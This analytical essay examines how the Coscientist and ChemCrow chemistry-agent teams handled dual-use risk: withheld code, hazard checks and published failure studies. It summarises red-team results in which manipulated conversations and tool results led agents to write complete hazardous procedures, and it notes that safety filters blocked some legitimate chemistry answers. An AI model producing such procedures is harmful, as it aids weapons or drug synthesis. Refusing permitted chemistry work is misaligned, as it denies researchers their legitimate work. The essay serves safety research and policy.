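In the October preprint, Bran and colleagues write that the public version of the code has the main agent set-up and 12 of the original tools, up from ten in June. They add that a separate online collection contains all the study's experiments. They no longer give a reason for leaving out the remaining tools.

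A similar change appears on the Python Package Index, a site from which programmers install software. On the page for version 0.3.4 of the ChemCrow package, the developers explained that some tools were missing "because of API usage restrictions and dual-use concern". An API is a connection through which one program uses another, and its owner can limit who uses it and how. On the page for version 0.3.24, they mentioned only the API restrictions and linked to an online demonstration of the agent.

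API restrictions are a plausible reason. IBM had allowed the team to use its robot only for the published syntheses, so the team couldn't have given the public access even if it had seen no danger in doing so. But the same restrictions applied when the team still listed dual use as a second reason. It may have dropped that reason because it decided the remaining tools were harmless, or just to shorten the notice.

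Neither notice lists the missing tools, so it's hard to judge whether the omissions make the package safer. Leaving out a synthesis planner or the connection to a robot would make it less capable of harm, while leaving out ControlledChemicalCheck would make it more capable of harm. Both notices warn that the package won't reproduce the paper's results, so readers can't rely on the article's description of ChemCrow's safeguards to know what the package includes.

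The table compares the two teams' decisions.

| | Coscientist | ChemCrow |
|---|---|---|
| **First preprint** | Safety study in the main text, with run logs in an appendix | Warning in the abstract and a demonstration of misuse |
| **Journal article** | One paragraph in the main text, with the study in the supplement | Section on unintended risks and a stronger chemical check |
| **Published code** | Simpler implementation | Main agent set-up and 12 of 18 tools, as of October 2023 |
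| **Withheld** | Full code, data and prompts | Remaining tools |
| **Stated reason** | Safety concerns | At first safety or dual use, later only API restrictions |
| **Condition for full release** | Development of US regulations | None stated |

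## Were these good choices, and what have others taken from them?

Withholding Coscientist's code was a reasonable precaution in April 2023, but it gave only modest protection, and that protection has probably shrunk since. ChemCrow's openness let outsiders test it, though the main argument for releasing it applies better to trained chemists than to the beginners the team hoped to help. Later papers mostly mention the two systems' safety work in passing, and only a few build on it.

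### The case for withholding Coscientist's code

Someone who wants to rebuild Coscientist from a published description has to write the prompts, connect the modules and work out by trial and error why runs fail, and a person with little programming experience may give up. Withholding the code is also reversible, since a team can publish it later but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. When Boiko and colleagues posted their preprint, GPT-4 had been out for four weeks and nobody knew how capable an agent built on it could be. Waiting had few drawbacks for them and gave model developers and laboratories time to improve their safeguards.

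Withholding the code mainly stops people who can't program, because the team later told readers they could reproduce the outcomes with public agent frameworks. Those who are skilled chemists hardly need the agent, and those who aren't would probably fail in the laboratory. Current models can also write much of the missing code, so fewer people face this obstacle than in 2023.

Withholding also prevents readers from checking whether the full system does what the article reports, although *Nature*'s reviewers could try the web application. The journal faced a similar complaint in May 2024, after it published AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting molecular structures, without the code. ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion piece from a society of American biochemists, asks how anyone can verify research without the tools. It also objects that DeepMind's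 promise of an academic release within six months was vague and not binding. By that standard, Coscientist's promise is worse, because readers can check whether a six-month deadline has been met, but nobody can tell when US regulation has developed enough.

Boiko and colleagues would have done better to set a date for reviewing the decision, or to let vetted researchers use the full system, as the reviewers had. Vetted access would have kept most of the protection and made the results easier to verify. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends tying access to verified users and purposes, and warns that too much secrecy can obstruct independent safety research.

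### The case for releasing ChemCrow

Bran and colleagues argue that ChemCrow's risks resemble those of its individual tools. Their argument is most convincing for people who install the package themselves. They need to set up Python software and obtain access keys for outside services, and anyone who can do that can also register for IBM's free synthesis planner and query it directly.

The ChemCrow team also wanted openness so that other researchers could give oversight and feedback, and this worked to some extent. He et al. and the *LabSafety Bench* researchers both tested ChemCrow, and neither group could have run the same tests on the full Coscientist. But the public ChemCrow package lacks some of the tools described in the article, so testing it isn't the same as testing the published system.

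The marginal-risk argument is weaker for beginners, who gain the most from having an agent run the tools. In the same part of the article, Bran and colleagues write that systems like ChemCrow "empower non-expert researchers", but they leave out this benefit when they compare ChemCrow with the separate tools.

The ChemCrow paper seems to rely on human control as a safeguard, since it states that operators and expert chemists closely review work on any automated platform. The laboratory provides that review, so it doesn't cover someone working by hand. A user could follow ChemCrow's procedures at a bench, because its planning tool translates the robot's steps into ordinary language.

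White, a ChemCrow co-author, has since helped develop a more useful way to think about this. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2026) describes misuse as a chain of barriers. Someone has to choose a compound, plan its synthesis, obtain ingredients and equipment, make it, purify it and scale up. How hard each step is depends on whether the person is a layperson, belongs to a small, committed group or works for a state. The paper's example of a small group is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

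ChemCrow mainly makes it easier to plan a synthesis. A layperson still faces the other barriers, and a state already employs chemists who can do the planning. The added risk is therefore probably greatest from small groups that have money and some equipment but no experienced synthetic chemist. The ChemCrow article doesn't discuss such groups.

The argument also gets easier to make with every release. *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025) makes a similar case for a new chemistry model, arguing that the model mainly organises existing knowledge. If each team compares its system only with what is already public, including the previous team's system, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody assessed.

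### Who benefits from a published failure study?

The Coscientist study probably helped developers more than misusers, but the team could have given the same warning while disclosing less. A misuser can find out in a minute whether a model will answer, without reading a paper. Developers may never think to check, and Urbina and his colleagues admitted in 2022 that they hadn't considered how their own software could be misused. The Coscientist study gave developers specific problems to work on, such as refusals that came only after a web search.

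They could have learned this without the full run logs, which also showed everyone what the model had proposed. Moving the study to the journal article's supplement weakened the warning, and it did not reduce the exposure because the preprint and its logs stayed online.

*Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) also included more detail as a preprint than in its journal version, *Risks of AI Scientists* (2025). The preprint reproduced a disguised request about making an illegal drug and part of ChatGPT's reply. The journal version says only that such requests exist, and argues that the benefits of publishing the vulnerabilities far outweigh the risks, partly because other people could already have identified them. This marginal-risk reasoning is more convincing here than for ChemCrow, because a general warning gives a misuser no practical help.

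The more recent *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* (Yao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether manipulated conversations and tool results could lead chemistry agents to write out complete hazardous procedures. The team published the hazard classes and overall results but kept the substances, prompts and outputs private. Developers can still learn how often the agents failed and which defences helped, but outsiders can't check the individual verdicts.

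### How reviews describe the two papers

Tang and colleagues want developers to put risk control ahead of autonomy. They propose licences for users, audits of usage logs, limits on the actions an agent can take and expert approval before it uses critical tools.

The journal version describes Coscientist's warnings and then says that ChemCrow introduced its safety tool "to address these safety concerns", so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that one team was responding to the other. The two groups worked independently, and the ChemCrow article doesn't present its checks as a response to Coscientist. Tang and colleagues also go too far in writing that specialised red-teaming of scientific agents is absent, because the eleven-prompt study was a small example of it.

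Other reviews take less from the two papers. *From intuition to AI*, a review of how drug researchers represent molecules, only lists safety assessment among the jobs of ChemCrow's tools. The ethics section of *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) repeats Tang and colleagues' view that safeguarding must come before capability. These citations don't show that anybody changed a system because of the two papers.

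In a later paper, Campbell and colleagues overstate what happened, citing the ChemCrow preprint for "concrete examples where LLMs have assisted in synthesizing dangerous compounds". The preprint showed that the agent could help plan such work, but the team made only harmless compounds. The error is surprising because White co-wrote both papers.

### Evidence of influence on later work

The best evidence that ChemCrow's checks influenced later work comes from Yao and colleagues, who cite the ChemCrow article when they introduce checks of this kind. They tested a lookup of known hazards and a separate screen of candidate compounds or final answers. Without defences, the agents wrote complete hazardous procedures in 25.6% of 1,728 runs. The lookup reduced this to 9.2% and the screen to 11.0%. With general defences against manipulated inputs, the rate was 15% to 22.5% in the tests where they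 applied.

The results support ChemCrow's decision to use a fixed check. But all the targets were known hazards, which are the easiest case for a lookup, and about one run in eleven still failed. New compounds would probably be harder to catch. Yao and colleagues also used simulated tools and their own versions of the checks, so the figures don't measure ChemCrow itself. Nobody tested whether the procedures would work.

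Some of the clearest follow-up work is by the original authors. In a 2026 study with Wang and Tyrin, Boiko again entered compounds in several notations, this time on a much larger scale. White, working with Campbell and Herington, examines whether leaving sensitive data out of a public dataset prevents a model from learning about it.

They trained a neural network to predict lipophilicity, which is how much more readily a molecule dissolves in an oily solvent than in water, and treated the molecules with the highest values as a harmless stand-in for sensitive data. When a tenth of the dataset was sensitive, leaving those molecules out didn't make the network worse at predicting them, because it could extrapolate from the rest. Replacing them with similar molecules worked better. At the strongest setting, the correlation between predicted and true values fell by 100% for the sensitive molecules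 and by 12% for the others. The method harmed predictions for the other molecules much more when most of the dataset was sensitive.

This suggests that a gap in a public dataset may give less protection than its owners expect. It doesn't show whether withholding an agent's prompts works, since prompts aren't training data.

Other chemistry papers have done less. *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap* lists safeguards, including user authentication and monitoring, only as things developers could add. Neither Yao and colleagues nor Campbell and colleagues adopt anything like Coscientist's release condition, and Campbell and colleagues published their code.

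### Journal and conference rules

*Nature* leaves such decisions largely to its editors. In Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), the editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, says that the journal accepts that authors sometimes can't share code openly. The editors consider biosecurity, among other factors, and work with authors on alternatives such as pseudocode, which describes a program's logic without working code. Coscientist's simpler implementation fits this approach. Skipper doesn't say there when authors should release withheld material, a question Coscientist also left open.

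Conference rules can depend heavily on what authors say about their own work. *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) answers "No" to a checklist question about whether it describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, explaining that the paper "poses no such risks". That may be right for this system, but readers can't judge it from one sentence. A useful checklist would have authors state what the agent can plan or carry out, and what happens when someone requests a listed weapon chemical.

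*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points to a 2022 World Health Organization framework that gives funders, publishers and governments some of the responsibility alongside scientists. However, it was written for the life sciences, so a chemistry agent doesn't fit neatly within it.

### Who provides the protection now?

When people use a company's hosted model, the developer is now best placed to stop misuse because it can screen every request and answer. How well this works depends on the model. Wang and colleagues found refusal rates ranging from near 0% to near 100%. Yao and colleagues tested four models, which produced complete hazardous procedures in 9% to 37% of runs.

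Developers can also add a classifier, a separate model that screens conversations. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) includes instructions for one that looks for chemical weapons as defined by the Chemical Weapons Convention. ChemCrow's check uses lists from the same treaty, but this classifier also considers a conversation's purpose and allows ordinary academic and medical chemistry. Neither is designed to catch requests for illegal drugs. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) covers both weapons and drugs, and its weights are public, so a small academic team could add it to an agent without building its own classifier.

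Stricter screening can hinder legitimate work. Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025) tested models on more than 2,700 chemistry questions in *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, which ChemCrow's Schwaller co-wrote. They note that hosted models' safety mechanisms probably lowered some scores by preventing answers.

Developers have much less control over open-weight models, because users can run them on their own computers without anyone monitoring the conversation. Protection then depends more on chemical suppliers and laboratories. Cloud labs can refuse an experiment, but only if the user brings it to them. *Building Barricades* (2026), which concerns the biological production of toxins, proposes linking model safeguards with supplier screening by making a model's answers to malicious requests easier for the screening to detect. It says this needs more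 research, partly to avoid giving altered answers to legitimate users.

An agent's developers can do little to stop someone who builds a different one, but they do decide whether their own has a fixed check and whether it can order chemicals or start a robot without approval. When Yao and colleagues tested existing research agents, one designed to write preparation recipes gave complete hazardous procedures in 45% of cases. Some others rarely or never did, but they also completed few of the harmless tasks, so their low rates are weak evidence that they were safe.
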